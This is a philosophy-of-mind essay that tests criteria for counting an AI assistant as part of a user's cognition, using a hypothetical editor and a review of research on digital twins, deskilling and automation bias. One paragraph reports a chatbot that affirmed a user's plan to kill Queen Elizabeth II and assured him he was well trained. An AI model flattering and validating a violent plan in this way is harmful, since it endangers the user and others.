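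The formula has its own weaknesses. If Ana had declined 148 of the 200 familiar submissions, a program that always answered "decline" would also score 74%. The tolerance grows with the differences between people, which lowers the standard an AI has to meet. If the coefficient of variation were 30%, Zhao's scheduling assistant would need to be right only 52.5% of the time. The score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, although an equivalent system would make the same pattern of errors, according to Zhao's general account of functionalism.

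Ana's 80% isn't an upper limit either. Suppose she has a stable opinion of each submission but departs from it 11.3% of the time by chance. Her two decisions then match if she follows her opinion both times or departs from it both times, which happens about 80% of the time (0.887² + 0.113²). An assistant that always predicted her stable opinion would match her decision 88.7% of the time, more often than she matches herself.

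### Does behavior show everything that matters?

A score based on behavior would miss anything necessary for thinking that made no difference to what people do. Zhao assumes nothing like this exists, at least for functions whose results an AI can learn from examples. Zhao expects many everyday functions to be learnable, because people's behavior varies in fewer ways than it might. In one study of smartphone data, seven measures of activity varied almost as if there were only two. Zhao accepts that researchers would have to check this separately for each domain, and taste in short stories may well be more complicated.

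The assumption rests on functionalism, which Zhao calls non-negotiable for the theory. Zhao argues that any hidden ingredient of thinking that plays a functional role would eventually show in behavior, and the AI could learn it.

But a functional role also includes effects on other states inside the person. Two students might give the same answers in a math exam, one by working them out and the other by remembering last year's solutions. Psychologists would say the students used different processes. A different exam would reveal the difference, but nobody can be sure that the tests they run will reveal every such difference. Zhao's own requirement of structural correspondence means looking inside the AI. If behavior were enough, the internal organization of a system that handled every new input correctly shouldn't matter.

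Zhao says the assumption would be refuted if a system matched a person on the tasks it was trained on but kept failing on related tasks that the person found easy. Ana's assistant looks like a mild case, with 74% on familiar submissions and 60% on new ones. Zhao could reply that the assistant needs more data, but Zhao also counts it as a refutation if accuracy stops improving for more than two years despite at least ten times as much data. The assistant's six months with Ana are too short to test this.

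The objection that a model of the weather isn't weather challenges the same assumption. Zhao's reply about feedback loops had problems, but Zhao also argues that anyone who makes the objection must believe real thinking has a hidden ingredient that the AI lacks, and should name an observable property that distinguishes the two. This is easy for weather, because simulated rain doesn't make anyone wet, but harder for arithmetic, because a simulated calculator really does add.

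Whether Zhao's reply works therefore depends on whether judging a story is more like adding or raining. If judging means getting from the story to a decision by the right kind of steps, an AI can do it. If it requires being moved by the story, the AI may only be predicting the judgments of someone who is. Zhao doesn't claim to transfer conscious experience, and expects readers who reject functionalism to reject the theory. Even for a functionalist, a perfect score would show only that the assistant judges as Ana does, and a system with no connection to her could do that.

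### Models of individual people

Researchers have tested how well language models called digital twins can predict particular people's answers. The people answer without seeing their twins' predictions, so these studies don't measure coupling. In an early study from 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports their results as a fraction of how consistently the same people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Twins given interviews and surveys reached 0.86 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and 0.66 on economic games. A model given only demographic details, such as age and sex, reached 0.74 on the survey.

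In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 people in the United States, who each answered about 500 questions. They built a digital twin of each person from most of the answers and tested it on 88 held-back questions, mainly from classic experiments on judgment and a study of what people would buy. For yes-or-no questions, they counted how often the twin's answer matched the person's. For numerical questions, the score was 1 minus the distance between the two answers as a fraction of the possible range.

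By this measure, the twins were 71.7% accurate. People who answered the same questions again at least two weeks later were 81.7% accurate, so the twins reached about 88% of human consistency. With a tolerance of 8%, Zhao's threshold would be 75.2%, and the twins would fall below it. The 88% also overstates their performance, because random answers were 59.2% accurate. The twins covered only 56% of the distance from random answers to human consistency.

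Some of the errors were systematic. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to avoid a flu with a 10% chance of doing so. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of the twins did. When people guessed a series of outcomes, about 30% used the best strategy, whereas every twin did. A system that makes better decisions than the person it represents still predicts that person's decisions wrongly. These twins ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed, but the larger GPT-4.1 scored no higher than about 72% in the same study.

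Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put the same twins through a harder test. They invited people from the original sample to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them did. The studies covered 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers compared the full twins with versions of the model that knew less about each person:

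| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A high score in the accuracy column can mislead. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833, so a model can do well by always answering near the middle. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. It was higher for the full twins than for the other versions, but still weak. These comparisons are with other models and with chance. They don't include people's own answers on a second occasion, so they don't give a ratio to compare with Zhao's threshold.

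Personal information helped more in the study by Park and colleagues than in those by Peng and colleagues. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because the interviews in the earlier study partly overlapped with the survey questions. Their own studies used new questions, so they are the better test of generalization.

More recent work supports this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would, using texts by those people. Many models gave answers close to the average person's or to their own defaults. GPT-4 did better than the others, but only for some traits, and the paper concludes that a low average error is not evidence that a model can predict individuals. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), existing tests mainly show how well digital twins predict answers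 that researchers already have, not how far they could replace asking people. Zhao's claim that an AI can take over part of someone's thinking would need even stronger evidence.

Unlike these twins, Ana's assistant has worked alongside a person for six months, so it might know her better than they knew the people they represented. The experimenter could test this by erasing its memory of her and repeating the test. Suppose that without this memory it predicts 61% of her decisions on familiar kinds of submissions and 59% on new kinds. The memory would then add 13 percentage points on familiar kinds but only one on new kinds. On new kinds, the assistant would be doing little more than guessing what a typical editor would decide.

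## Bidirectional adaptation: showing that each side has changed to fit the other

The assistant's memory helps it predict Ana's decisions on familiar kinds of submission, so it has learned something about her in particular. Bidirectional adaptation requires that Ana has also changed to fit the assistant. Short-term influence isn't enough, because a recommendation might change one decision without changing how she judges stories.

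### Zhao's three demands

Zhao turns the condition into three demands:

- **Learning this user.** The system learns how this person makes decisions, beyond what it could learn from users in general.
- **Dependence on this system.** The person's thinking changes in ways that depend on this system. Removing it lowers performance by more than switching to an equivalent tool would.
- **Mutual dependence.** The two sets of changes depend on each other over a sustained period. Zhao proposes at least six months.

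People adapt to spell-checkers, but a spell-checker doesn't learn how its user makes decisions, so it fails the first demand. Mutual dependence is the hardest demand to meet. Suppose the assistant detects that Ana prefers short stories and starts to mention length at the top of each report. She then gives length more weight because she reads about it first, and the assistant learns from her new decisions. If she had instead become stricter about length because paper prices rose, the assistant would have adapted to her, but she would not have adapted to it.

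These demands may exclude too much, as the demand for personal influence did with the Tetris button. Critics of extended cognition accept the silicon circuit that restores Diva's ability to divide as a real case of it, but the circuit would not meet these demands if it never changed after the operation. Mutual adaptation is also not enough to make two things one mind, since tennis partners who have played together for years have each changed to fit the other. Zhao relies on functional equivalence and causal coupling to exclude such cases.

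### What mutual information leaves out

Zhao expresses bidirectional adaptation as a formula:

*I*(*H*ₜ; *A*ₜ) > τ

*H*ₜ and *A*ₜ are the states of the person and the AI at time *t*, and τ is a threshold. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin.

Suppose Ana and the assistant agree on 80 of 100 submissions, accepting 40 and declining 40. Of the other 20, Ana accepts 10 that the assistant would decline and declines 10 that it would accept. She therefore accepts half of all the submissions, so someone who hasn't seen the assistant's recommendation has 1 bit of uncertainty about her decision. Someone who has seen it can predict her decision with 80% confidence, which leaves −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. The mutual information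 is the difference, about 0.28 bits.

Now suppose Ana has never seen the assistant's recommendations and the assistant has never seen her decisions. Half of the submissions are good. Ana and the assistant each judge 88.7% of submissions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They therefore agree on about 80% of submissions and share 0.28 bits, as in the earlier calculation of Ana's consistency with herself. Neither has adapted to the other, but the quality of the submissions is a common cause of both sets of judgments.

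Tracking mutual information over time would not solve the problem. If the submissions became easier, so that Ana and the assistant were each right 95% of the time, the figure would rise to about 0.55 bits without any adaptation. It is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show who has changed. It would reach its maximum of 1 bit if Ana approved every recommendation, or if she always did the opposite of what the assistant recommended.

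Zhao sets the threshold by measuring the mutual information between human collaborators on the same task. Two editors who agree on 85 of 100 submissions share about 0.39 bits, so Ana and her assistant would fall below the threshold. But the editors also read the same stories, and that common cause raises their figure too. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) also suggests measuring coupling by the mutual information between human and AI decisions, and its measure has the same weakness.

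Zhao recognizes part of the difficulty. A person and an AI might both drift toward what is typical of their culture, or the person might anchor on the AI's answers. Zhao therefore wants tests to show that a particular person and AI have converged more than a person and a non-personalized system would. This requirement is sensible, but the formula doesn't include it.

### Allowing for the shared input

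One remedy is to measure how much information Ana's decision and the assistant's recommendation share once we know the submission's quality, *S*. This is written *I*(*H*; *A* | *S*). In the case without adaptation, Ana accepts 88.7% of the good submissions whether or not the assistant recommends them, so knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict her decision on a good submission. The same is true of bad submissions, so the measure is correctly zero.

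This works only if the tester measures quality well. If a panel rates the stories but overlooks humor, and both Ana and the assistant respond to humor, some mutual information will remain even though neither has adapted.

This remedy can also hide real adaptation. Suppose that after six months Ana has come to care about the same features of a story as the assistant does. They now agree because both respond to those features, so a tester who controls for everything in the story will remove the agreement that adaptation produced. To detect a lasting change in how Ana judges, the tester has to compare her judgments at different times.

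Each week, the tester could give Ana and the assistant the same kinds of test story, separately, and record how strict each is about sentimentality. Call these scores *H*ₜ and *A*ₜ. Transfer entropy measures whether the assistant's score this week helps to predict Ana's score next week, beyond what her own score this week already predicts:

*T*(*A* → *H*) = *I*(*H*ₜ₊₁; *A*ₜ | *H*ₜ)

The tester can calculate *T*(*H* → *A*) in the same way, and if the two are adapting to each other, both figures should be above zero. Transfer entropy therefore suits the question better than Zhao's formula. But six months of weekly tests give only about 25 pairs of successive weeks, which is very little data for estimating it.

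A common cause can also act on the two sides at different speeds. Suppose the publisher asks for less sentimental fiction. The assistant applies the instruction immediately, while Ana takes a month to adopt it. The assistant's change will then predict hers without having caused it. The tester has to intervene to rule this out.

### Swapping and freezing

Suppose Ana and another editor have each used their own assistant for six months, then swap. A panel of experienced editors calls 82% of Ana's decisions sound when she uses her own assistant and 78% when she uses his. The other editor scores 80% with his own and 77% with hers. Each editor does better with their own assistant, so each pair has some special fit. If one assistant were simply better, both editors would do better with that one.

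The exchange doesn't show which side produced the fit. Loading another editor's record into Ana's assistant, as in the earlier trial, would help to show what it has learned about her. To find out what Ana has learned about the assistant, the tester can load her record into a comparable assistant that she has never used. Both assistants then have the same information about her. She should practice with the new one before the test, because anyone is clumsy with unfamiliar software. If her decisions are still worse with it, she may have learned things about the old assistant that don't carry over, such as which of the doubts it flags to take seriously.

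Neither test shows that the changes depend on each other. For that, the tester has to stop one side from responding. Nobody can freeze an editor for six months, but it is possible to control what the assistant learns. The tester could randomly assign many editors to three arrangements:

- The assistant keeps learning from its editor's current decisions.
- The assistant's memory stays as it was on the first day.
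- The assistant keeps changing, but learns only from decisions its editor made before the trial.

If editors change by the same amount under all three arrangements, their changes don't depend on the assistant's responses to them. If they change in a distinctive way only when the assistant learns from their current decisions, that would be good evidence of mutual dependence. The result would describe editors on average, because Ana can spend those six months under only one of the arrangements.

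### Redistributed work and lost skill

A person who adapts to a system may get worse at working without it. Suppose the panel judges Ana's decisions at the start and again after six months. The table gives the percentage it calls sound, with each figure based on 1,000 submissions.

| Kind of submission | Ana alone at the start | Ana alone after six months | Ana with the assistant after six months |
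|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 75 | 66 | 82 |
| New | 70 | 61 | 64 |

The standard error of the difference between two of these figures is about 2 points, so chance could explain the assistant's 3-point benefit on new kinds after six months, but probably not the larger differences.

Zhao says work has been redistributed, not lost, if the person and system together perform at least as well as the person did alone at the start. Skill has been lost if the person alone and the pair both do worse on novel challenges. By this rule, Ana's work on familiar kinds has been redistributed, since the pair's score of 82 is higher than her initial solo score of 75. She has lost skill on new kinds, since both 61 and 64 are lower than 70.

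But Ana's own score fell by nine points on both kinds of submission. The verdicts differ only because the assistant makes up for her decline on familiar submissions. "Redistributed" therefore describes how well the work now gets done, and it can apply even if Ana has become a worse judge of familiar stories. Her decline might not matter to a magazine that always has the assistant available, but it might matter to Ana if she wants to work elsewhere.

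Zhao's rule also can't identify integration by itself. Someone who forgets long division after buying a pocket calculator can still divide better with it than they once could alone. This would count as redistribution under the rule, although the calculator hasn't changed to fit its owner. The rule helps interpret a decline in unaided performance only after other evidence has shown that the system and the person have adapted to each other.

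Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two effects. Tool-removal cost is the current difference between performance with and without the tool. The epistemic transfer effect is how much earlier use of the tool changes later, unaided performance on new items, compared with some other kind of practice. After six months, Ana's tool-removal cost is 16 points on familiar kinds of items and 3 on new kinds, but her unaided score has fallen by nine points on both. Someone who tested her only by taking the assistant away would wrongly conclude that her skill at judging new kinds had hardly changed.

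Zhao's requirement that the person depend on this system has a similar problem. Taking away a good assistant would lower Ana's score even on the first day, before she had time to adapt, so the tester also needs her score from before she had the assistant.

Even a fall from 75 to 66 might have another cause, such as harder submissions or a tired editor. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a stronger design for studying tools that help people check work. Teams get the tool in a random order, so that those still waiting provide a comparison, and work without it during controlled assessments. Researchers could also randomly assign some teams to extra training. If regular practice without the assistant kept editors like Ana at 75, lack of practice would be the likely cause of the decline.

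### People who adapt to a fixed system

The best-known experiments on human–AI feedback loops show that people change, but not that an AI and an individual change together. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained a neural network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When they trained it on random answers with the same small bias, it chose "more sad" every time.

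Fifty new people then judged 300 sets each. They answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for each set, so they were not merely copying it. A group who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

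In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right, and worked with three algorithms in turn. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised people's own overestimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The change in people's estimates therefore depended on which algorithm they used. This is only partial evidence of dependence on a particular system, because any other algorithm with the same outputs would presumably have had the same effect.

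In the experiment with faces, the network learned from one group of people and then influenced another. It never learned from the second group, and it did not change while they used it. In this respect, the experiment resembles the arrangement in which the assistant's memory stays as it was on the first day. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the induced bias lasts.

A robotic thumb is a clearer case of only the person adapting. Kieliba, Clode and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation*, gave people an extra thumb that straps to the right hand opposite the natural thumb. Wearers move it by pressing sensors under their big toes. Twenty people trained with the thumb for five days, wearing it about four hours a day, while 11 others wore a version that didn't move.

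The people with the working thumb became better at touching it to their fingertips, even blindfolded, and felt more strongly that it was part of their body. They also moved their natural fingers differently from the control group. But they performed worse on most of the training tasks than the people who used only their own fingers.

Kieliba and colleagues scanned participants' brains before and after training, while they moved their natural fingers without wearing the robotic thumb. In the group that trained with a working thumb, the patterns of brain activity for different fingers of the right hand became more alike. The left hand showed no such change, and neither did the control group. But the difference in change between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the scans are not firm evidence that controlling the thumb caused it. The researchers could not tell whether the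 change was useful, harmful or a side effect.

The thumb did not adapt to its wearers. *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control and learning* describes a later experiment with the same device, in which a given pressure always moved the thumb to the same position, whoever was wearing it. Researchers could study adaptation on both sides with a thumb that gradually adjusted to each wearer's toes.

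### What happens to skill after AI use

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In one, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5 and then three more without it. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others. Part of this gap may be an artifact, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by using the AI.

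A second experiment avoided this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap among the 585 people analyzed was smaller, 71% against 77%, but still statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. This doesn't show that asking for answers caused the lower scores, since people chose how to use the AI. The overall gap may reflect missed practice rather than the loss of an established skill, because the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and the control group practiced every problem alone.

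Other results are mixed. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people averaged 27.3 of 64 discs at the end of a game round with an AI's help and 21.5 without it. They had no reliable advantage in later rounds without the AI, and those who had done best with it tended to do worst alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

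Trattner reviews other studies, including one by Karny and colleagues that found no loss of skill after people used AI in a decision-making task. The longest of these followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After the students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The study is long enough to meet Zhao's standard, but its conclusion depends on assumptions about students who adopted AI at different times, and it does not show that the AI adapted to each student.

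*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of an established skill, doctors' ability to find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports several objections, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

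A more recent trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 31.9% of procedures before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the before and after results were almost the same. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

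This is the kind of comparison Zhao's rule needs, because it includes performance with the AI and without it, both before and after. The less experienced doctors did better with the AI than they had alone, so their work would count as redistributed under the rule, even though they could do it about as well as before once the AI was gone. This confirms the rule's weakness, since an ordinary useful tool would produce the same results.

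### GPS and spatial memory

Zhao cites research on GPS to warn that people may become dependent on systems they use habitually. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes without GPS. Drivers with more lifetime GPS experience noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps, but the correlations were weak (−0.26 and −0.22).

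About three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS for more hours since the first test showed a steeper decline in map drawing, with a correlation of −0.52. Seven of the 22 correlations the researchers examined between GPS habits and changes in performance were significant. That is more than chance would usually produce, but 13 people are too few to estimate the effect's size reliably.

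Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS caused the decline, rather than poor spatial memory leading people to use GPS more. Their evidence is that people who used GPS more did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. This evidence is weak because, in the same study, these ratings were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people with higher ratings did worse on part of the test. *How is GPS used?* adds that other studies link dependence on GPS to anxiety about finding the way, which might itself lead people to use GPS.

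The study also did not test how well the drivers navigated with GPS, so it can't show whether navigation had been redistributed between driver and device or lost, a distinction Zhao's rule requires.

### Which demands the studies test

| Study | Learning this user | Dependence on this system | Mutual dependence over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot | No: the AI learned from other people or followed fixed rules | Partly: different algorithms had different effects | No |
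| Liu and colleagues | No | Partly: people did worse after losing the AI, but nobody switched to an equivalent tool | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | No | Partly: the doctors stopped using the AI, with no lasting change found | No |
| Dahmani and Bohbot | No | Partly: correlations with GPS use, but no comparison with another aid | No |
| Kieliba and colleagues | No: the thumb responded in a fixed way | Partly: a comparison with a thumb that didn't move | No |

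Zhao cites two other studies as signs of deeper coupling. In one, programmers reorganized their work around the coding assistant Copilot. In the other, people who wrote with an opinionated language model moved toward its opinions, and the change lasted beyond the session. Zhao accepts that anchoring or loss of skill might explain both results, and that neither study tested all three demands.

The experiments also show that a person can start to change long before six months. People judged faces differently within 300 trials and used their fingers differently within five days. A longer study is needed to tell whether such changes last and whether the system responds to them. Twelve people from the robotic-thumb experiment had another brain scan seven to ten days after training ended, and by then the change in their brains had probably begun to fade.

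## Access, trust and endorsement

Ana can adapt to her assistant by learning when to ignore it, so her adapting to it doesn't show that she relies on what it tells her. Reliance matters because it is the main reason Clark and Chalmers give for counting the information in Otto's notebook among his beliefs.

### Four features of Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers pick out four features that make it natural to say Otto already believes what he has written down:

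- **Constant use.** When the notebook might hold relevant information, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- **Easy access.** He can get the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** When he retrieves something, he accepts it at once.
- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information earlier, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Constant use separates a belief from a fact that someone could look up, because a belief guides whatever actions it bears on. If Otto consulted an address only one time in five, it would guide few of his walks. Likewise, the contents of a personal organizer are less clearly its owner's beliefs if she often answers "I don't know" without opening it. A tester therefore has to count the times Otto could have used the notebook but didn't. If he needs a name, date or address 50 times in a week and opens the notebook for 46 of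 them, he uses it 92% of the time.

Access involves both speed and success, and success matters more. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her thinking. She may recall the museum's address inefficiently, but they think she clearly believes it. They would hesitate if she had to struggle to recall it and sometimes failed, or if she needed a psychotherapist's help. So a tester can record how long Otto takes to find an entry, but should give more weight to the share of attempts in which he doesn't find it in time to use it. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower or in the dark, but a few such failures don't disqualify it, because it only has to be generally available.

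Automatic endorsement makes an entry in Otto's notebook work as a belief rather than as evidence. Someone who weighs an entry before accepting it treats it like a remark from another person. The obvious measure of automatic endorsement is the share of retrieved entries that Otto acts on without a check such as calling the museum.

The past-endorsement criterion is meant to exclude information that the person has never considered. A tester can measure past endorsement by tracing each entry in Otto's notebook to its origin and counting the entries that record something he had accepted.

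In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark later defended the argument with a case from the film *Memento*. Its hero, Leonard, can't form new memories, so he uses notes, photographs and tattoos to hunt his wife's killer. Another character tells him that he doesn't know anything, because in ten minutes he will have forgotten their conversation. Clark thinks that Leonard's notes and tattoos could count as knowledge if he uses them constantly, can access them easily and endorses them automatically. Clark leaves out past endorsement as a condition. He also applies the conditions to anything non-biological that might belong to a person's cognitive system, whereas the 1998 paper applied them only to beliefs.

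Clark also relaxes the condition of automatic endorsement. The person need only accept the information "more-or-less" automatically, usually without scrutinizing it, and trust it about as much as a clear memory. Under these conditions, a book in Clark's home library is not part of his mind. Neither is Google on his phone, because he doesn't trust what it finds in this way. Other people usually don't meet the conditions either, though he allows rare exceptions.

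### The dispute over past endorsement

Clark and Chalmers doubted the requirement of past endorsement as soon as they stated it. A person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception, or because someone tampered with their memory, without consciously accepting it. If beliefs in the head don't need past endorsement, the parity principle gives no reason to demand it of beliefs in a notebook. The requirement also makes a person's history part of what it is to have a belief, although the paper's main argument concerns what drives behavior now. Clark and Chalmers suggest that one could drop the requirement, or keep it as long as having a belief depends mainly on present features.

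Rupert argued that requiring past conscious endorsement undermines the theory of extended cognition. Conscious endorsement presumably happens inside the person, so if every extended belief has to begin with it, the inner subject keeps the privileged position that the theory was meant to remove. But without the requirement, someone who constantly uses a fast, trusted directory service would count as believing every phone number in it, including thousands they have never looked up. *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* (Piredda and Di Francesco, 2020) reports that Clark accepted both points in 2008. He thought the requirement was too strong, but that dropping it would credit people with far too many beliefs.

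Piredda and Di Francesco propose replacing past endorsement with transparency in use. A process is transparent if the person doesn't notice it while using it, as with Heidegger's hammer, though the result of the process is available to consciousness. On their view, conscious states are the central cases of the mental. Other states, inside or outside the head, count as mental to the extent that they are suitably connected to conscious ones.

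This does not solve the problem of the directory. Piredda and Di Francesco accept that its contents could plausibly be the user's beliefs if the other three conditions hold and the user experiences the directory as transparent. Past endorsement was supposed to prevent this result, but their proposal only limits it to practiced users. They exclude web pages found through Google because nobody automatically accepts whatever is on the web, but the automatic endorsement condition already excluded those pages without requiring transparency.

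Heersmink's *Dimensions of integration* treats transparency as one of several dimensions that vary by degree, but *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind* denies that it is a criterion for extension. It presents transparency as a feature of situations in which we readily credit people with certain mental abilities and tendencies. One reason to doubt that transparency is necessary is that someone struggling to recall a name is aware of the effort, yet is still using her own memory. By the same reasoning, noticing a notebook shouldn't disqualify it from being part of a person's cognition.

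Ana's assistant shows what difference it makes to require past endorsement. Suppose she consults the edited record constantly, easily and without question, and it shows her welcoming stories narrated by animals. Clark's three conditions then imply that she believes this is her policy. If past endorsement is also required, she doesn't believe it, because she never accepted it. Clark and Chalmers ask the same question about a notebook that someone has tampered with, and leave it open. It seems more natural to say that Ana has been misled about her policy than that she has acquired a new belief. But if a surgeon had altered her brain to have the same effect, we would probably say that she had a false belief, and it is hard to explain why the assistant should be different.

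### Integration in the theory of knowledge

Epistemologists use "integration" for a different purpose. John Greco and Duncan Pritchard argue that a true belief is knowledge only if its truth owes enough to the person's own cognitive abilities. They therefore have to say which ways of forming beliefs are the person's own. Roughly, they count a process as part of someone's abilities when it works together with the other ways that person forms and checks beliefs.

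An example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer shows why they need this. A surgeon secretly gives a man called Truetemp an implant that measures the temperature and causes him to believe the correct figure. His beliefs are reliably true, but Lehrer denied that he knows the temperature, and many epistemologists agree. Yet the implant is always available, works immediately and produces beliefs that Truetemp accepts without question, so it seems to meet Clark's three conditions very well.

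The device has no connection to the rest of Truetemp's thinking, and he has no idea where these beliefs come from or how far to trust them. Eyesight does have such a connection, because people's other senses, memories and general knowledge can all correct what they see. For example, they learn that colors look wrong at dusk, and they take a sweater to the window before deciding whether it is black or blue.

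Palermos holds that extended cognition requires continuous two-way interaction, which fits this picture well. A person who keeps acting on a device and observing how it responds has many more chances to notice that something is wrong than someone who only receives its results.

Integration in the epistemologists' sense requires that people would probably notice if the process started to go wrong, and would then trust it less. They don't have to check every belief. Suppose someone filled Otto's notebook with false addresses and he kept following them to the wrong streets for weeks. His continued trust would be excellent evidence that he endorsed the notebook's contents automatically, but also good evidence that the notebook was not integrated with his abilities.

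The two requirements do not strictly contradict each other, because automatic endorsement helps to show that information works as a belief, whereas sensitivity to error helps to show that the belief is knowledge. People have plenty of beliefs that they formed badly and would never correct, and those beliefs are still theirs. Otto could therefore have extended beliefs without extended knowledge. This would also ease the worry about students who seem to know every date on their phones. But a tester who reports that a device is "integrated" has to say whether the result concerns belief or knowledge, because the same behavior can be evidence for one and against the other.

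### Contents the user never endorsed

Otto wrote everything in his notebook himself. Ana's assistant contains her past decisions, which she endorsed, but it also produces recommendations she hasn't seen before. If past endorsement is required, much of the assistant's record would therefore count as part of her cognition, but its advice would not. The advice can also be wrong in ways that a faithful record of her decisions can't.

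Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that when someone routinely trusts a personalized chatbot to help them remember and plan, its errors can become part of that person's own remembering and planning. One of Osler's examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who believed he was a trained assassin and spent weeks in 2021 telling a chatbot about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot assured him that he was well trained and that the plan could work, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler argues that a chatbot can help carry out a person's thinking while also seeming to be someone else who confirms it. Chail's chatbot made him more confident without independently checking what he told it.

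Margondai and colleagues conclude that automatic endorsement is the wrong standard for AI. Otto doesn't check the facts in his notebook, but a language model's output needs checking, so a person who uses one well doesn't meet the classical conditions. In their words, the model is "consulted, not extended". They suggest recognizing a second kind of extension for AI systems that adapt to their users. This kind would require users to trust the system only as much as its reliability warrants.

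They also describe automatic endorsement as the main way human–AI teams fail. Their evidence includes an experiment in which radiologists received wrong suggestions about mammograms from what they took to be an AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, with the most experienced radiologists losing the least. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

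Margondai and colleagues also cite evidence against automatic endorsement. In a review of 106 experiments, mostly with older and simpler systems, human–AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better than the human, the team scored about half a standard deviation below the AI alone. Automatic endorsement can't explain that shortfall, because people who accepted every answer would have scored as well as the AI. In a study of medical diagnosis, GPT-4 scored 92% alone, while doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it. The doctors who had access to GPT-4 would have done better if they had accepted more of its answers. The evidence supports the paper's weaker claim that people trust AI too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right.

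The proposed second kind of extension has a gap too. A good editor also trusts her colleagues according to how reliable they are, and this doesn't make them part of her mind. Calibrated trust may be the right way to use an AI, but a defender of extension still has to say what else makes the AI part of the user's thinking.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, reverse the usual question and ask whether a language model can itself have an extended memory. They built "Digital Andy" by connecting a GPT-3.5 model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications. When someone asks a question, an app finds relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question.

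One difficulty is that some of this material was already in the model, which could still identify Otto without the database when instructed to answer as Clark. Smart and colleagues reply that this internal copy doesn't matter. Inga could consult a notebook even though she remembers the address, and the notebook would then guide her as Otto's guides him. But if she read the entry, disregarded it and relied on her memory, there would be no reason to call the notebook part of her beliefs.

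They found it harder to answer the objection that the app, not the model, decides to search. Otto opens his notebook himself, but Digital Andy only receives passages that something else has selected. They conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, though not all three of them consider this objection so important. It wouldn't apply to models that decide for themselves when to search.

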